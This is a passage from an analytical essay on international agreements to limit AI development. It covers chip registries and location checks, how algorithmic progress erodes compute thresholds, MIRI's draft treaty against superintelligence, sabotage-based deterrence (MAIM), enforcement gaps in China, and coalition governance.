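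Belfield would introduce the system gradually. Chip makers would first give each advanced chip an identity number and report every sale to a registry. Later, the last registered holder would be responsible if a chip went missing, and inspectors would make random checks. Finally, manufacturers would build controls into the chips themselves. One control measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message. Every additional 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre adds about 10 milliseconds to the round trip, so a chip in Shanghai would answer too slowly to appear to be in Frankfurt. Another control slows or stops a chip unless it regularly receives a signed permit.

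Under Belfield's agreement, a developer's access to chips would depend on whether the country it operates in is certified, whereas the American remote-access rule depends on where a company's parent has its headquarters. A Chinese developer in a certified country could therefore get chips, while an American developer in an uncertified one could not. But the American government would have to give up using chips to stay ahead of China, or at least put safety first, and its current policy does neither.

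Belfield lists several drawbacks. Denying countries chips gives them a reason to smuggle, to build their own chip industry and to look for methods that need less computing power. The agreement would divide countries into those allowed to have the technology and those not, a common complaint about the nuclear treaty. China might see the agreement as hostile, although it would offer China a way to regain access to chips. In 2024 Belfield thought an independent Chinese supply of advanced chips was years or even decades away. Chinese developers are already turning to Huawei's chips, although these are still in short supply.

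### How long would a limit on chips last?

Methods that need less computing power may be a more serious problem than smuggling. A simple estimate uses 750 H100s, roughly the number at which the American remote-access rule begins. At 40 percent of their rated speed, together they perform

750 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

At this speed, 750 chips would take about 10.7 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. But Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year as training methods improve. If that continues, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in much less time.

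| Years of progress | Operations for the same capability | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 10.7 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 months |

To keep the training time at 10.7 years, governments would have to lower the limit from 750 chips to 250 after one year and to 28 after three. Even intelligence services may struggle to find clusters that small.

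The yearly rate is very uncertain. It comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the computing power needed halves about every 8 months but could not rule out anything from 5 to 14 months. After three years of progress, the 750 chips would still need 1.8 years if the halving time is 14 months, but only 27 days if it is 5 months. These halving times are based on how well language models up to 2023 predict text, and skills such as finding software flaws may improve at a different rate. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself saved as much computing power as about two years of typical progress.

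Some new methods may also work only on large clusters or stay secret, in which case a small developer abroad would benefit less. But a developer could distil a stronger model or start from a published one, and reach a dangerous level with much less training than is assumed in the table.

Chip limits therefore delay non-participants' progress. Developers with 750 chips will probably stay well behind those with 100,000, who benefit from the same improvements. But a model that is behind can still be dangerous, and a chip limit may keep such a model out of a non-participant's hands for only a few years.

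### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a much stricter treaty. They want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to control it. They think such a system could destroy humanity wherever someone built it, so the treaty treats a single violation anywhere as a danger to all.

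The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval above 10²². Members would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and open it to inspectors. Training a model with 10²⁴ operations would take 16 H100s about two years, but after three years of progress at the rate above, they could train an equally capable one in about four weeks. That is one reason the draft also restricts research into better training methods. Governments would have to interview researchers, keep track of where they worked, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Without these intrusive measures, members would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

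For countries that stay out, the draft becomes harsher in stages:

- Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chip-making equipment, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips.
- They could still rent chips in member countries under supervision, though members could end this too.
- If a country seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans and go to the UN Security Council.
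- As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

A country that left the agreement would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and members could still attack it afterwards if it began a forbidden project. The withdrawal rules are a response to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, built a bomb, and kept it despite sanctions.

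The provision for using force is legally the weakest part of the draft agreement. It relies on the right to self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and many governments reject the idea that a country may strike first at a danger that might appear later. Members can promise not to retaliate against each other, but a treaty can't take away the rights of a country that never signed it.

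The draft can't undo past releases either. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of them open-weight. They concede that nobody can stop people from using these models, so the draft only bans further training above 10²³ operations. Removing a model's refusals takes far less than that. The treaty might therefore prevent more capable models, but it would do little about misuse of current ones.

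Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. The United States and China have only recently agreed to a dialogue on AI, and neither has offered to stop training models. The draft is more useful as a guide to what a global ban would require than as a treaty governments might sign soon.

### Threatening sabotage instead of signing a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, each major power knows that its rivals will disable any AI project that seems close to giving it control over them. The rivals would start with secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and strike data centres only as a last resort. Knowing this, no government would start such a project. The strategy also depends on fear of an accident, since a rival that loses control of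 its system could harm everyone.

Governments have considered or used sabotage and force against other states' nuclear programmes before. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's programme but decided against it. Stuxnet, a computer worm that American and Israeli agencies reportedly built, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Fifteen years later Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, which suggests that the sabotage delayed the programme but did not end it.

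The threat may also become more dangerous over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects become well protected against hacking and other sabotage, a missile strike is the only threat left. A government might wrongly doubt that its rival would risk war over a data centre. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that nobody knows where countries' red lines are or how seriously they would take an attack on their AI infrastructure. It is also unclear whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets in a war.

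Deterrence works only against something others can see and hit. A campus with 100,000 chips is such a target, but if the number of chips needed for training falls by two-thirds each year, the important sites will become smaller and more numerous. A threat to bomb data centres is also no use against a model that people have already downloaded. Finally, deterrence requires rivals to agree, without talking, on when a project has gone too far, and they disagree about that even when they talk.

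### When a member cheats

A country can also sign an agreement and let its developers ignore it. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, faces this difficulty. It calls for a 20-year ban on the most powerful models and relies on national regulators to license smaller ones, stop training runs and prosecute offenders without political interference.

That independence would be hard to achieve in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party and enforcement tends to come in campaigns. Local governments are another weak point, because Beijing leaves much daily enforcement to them and rewards their leaders for growth. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong provinces protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only after Beijing sent its own inspectors. A city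 government proud of its local AI laboratory might similarly delay an inspection or help the laboratory falsify its paperwork.

Developers could also look for technical loopholes. A laboratory might use grey-market chips to train several models separately, each below the legal threshold, and then combine them. Nobody has publicly shown that this produces a frontier model, but a threshold that counts each run separately gives developers a reason to try. No limit on training would cover a modest model that gets better results by computing for longer when it is used.

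Other countries have these problems too. American states, for example, also compete for data centres, and American companies have lawyers who look for loopholes. But the problems suggest a different treaty design. China's civil nuclear industry has a fairly good record even though its regulators are not independent, partly because they are competent and the IAEA also inspects. An AI treaty could likewise rely less on regulators' independence and more on inspections that other members can check. It could also offer local authorities training and equipment, which would help them enforce the rules and let foreign experts see how those authorities work.

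Inspections matter less if a government no longer wants to keep the agreement. China has more reason to keep one while its developers need foreign chips, and that reason weakens as Chinese chip factories improve. The United States already has little to fear from losing access to other countries' chips or models. Both would need to keep getting something they value for as long as the agreement lasts, such as a share in the benefits of systems that members build together.

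### Which states have to take part?

The minimum coalition depends on the purpose of the agreement. Belfield's five places might be enough to limit chip exports. An import ban requires a market that developers can't do without, which probably means including the United States or the EU, and preferably both. Slowing frontier development itself requires the United States and China.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, they expect the next developer to reach the same level within a couple of years. They think a determined coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly all other countries by combining benefits and sanctions. This is plausible, because few countries could withstand losing both as trading partners,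 but it remains untested.

| Who stays out | What members can still do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| A small country with imported chips | Cut off new chips, keep out its products, offer it help and access | Recall models its developers have published |
| China | Limit its foreign chips, keep out its products, improve their own defences | Stop Chinese developers from using Chinese chips |
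| The United States | Regulate what American companies sell to them | Control most of the world's AI chips |

A small host is the easiest kind of outsider for members to deal with. If a Gulf state tried to become a compute haven, it would need a steady supply of foreign chips, and its government would have a lot to lose from a ban. The United Arab Emirates' experience with the FATF suggests that it, at least, would rather adapt than stay on a list. Members would also have time to respond while the haven built its data centres.

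If China stayed out, export limits would slow its developers but also encourage its chip industry. Chinese companies have a large home market, and many publish their models' weights. A threat to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country is hardly credible. Members could still reduce the risk from their own developers and use the delay to improve their defences, but this would fall far short of a worldwide ban.

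A coalition without the United States would be weaker still. American law controls most advanced chips, even those made in Taiwan. In theory the Netherlands could refuse to sell its chip-making machines and Taiwan could stop making chips for American companies, but both rely on American military protection. The coalition's remaining leverage would be access to the European market, where American developers earn enough that they would accept safety testing to keep selling there. If Europe asked for much more, the United States could threaten to retaliate and get an exemption for its companies, as it did with the minimum tax.

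### Who would be in charge?

A coalition strong enough to control outsiders could also abuse its power. In the draft from Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council approves inspections, appoints the head of the technical agency and can amend the treaty. It begins with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. They can act quickly when they agree, but either can block an inspection. Other treaty members can suggest amendments, which the council can ignore. A country such as India or Brazil that joined would accept limits on its industry from two rivals that were allowed to build far more capable systems first.

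Trager and colleagues see a similar problem in their own proposal and suggest a broader board. The IAEA reserves seats for whichever countries are most advanced in nuclear technology at the time, and an AI organisation could do the same while giving other countries a voice. Powerful states might refuse to join without extra influence, and weaker ones might if they had too little. Both would worry about spying, since governments are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Under the proposal, national regulators would deal with companies directly, which would keep more secrets within each country.

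An agreement could also threaten freedom inside member countries. A government that tracks chips, watches training runs and interviews researchers could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept this, but reply that the danger is greater without a treaty, because whoever controlled a superintelligence, perhaps as few as one to ten people, could gain unrivalled power. Their reply is persuasive for readers who expect superintelligence soon. For those who don't, the treaty would certainly bring surveillance in order to prevent a monopoly that might never arise. On either view, narrow powers, outside review and public reports would reduce the risk to freedom.

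Countries that don't build frontier models need a reason to join besides fear of punishment. The Montreal Protocol paid poorer members for new equipment, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could offer certified countries chips, safe models and help with inspections. A government that gets something it needs is less likely to see the rules as a way for the leading countries to stay ahead.
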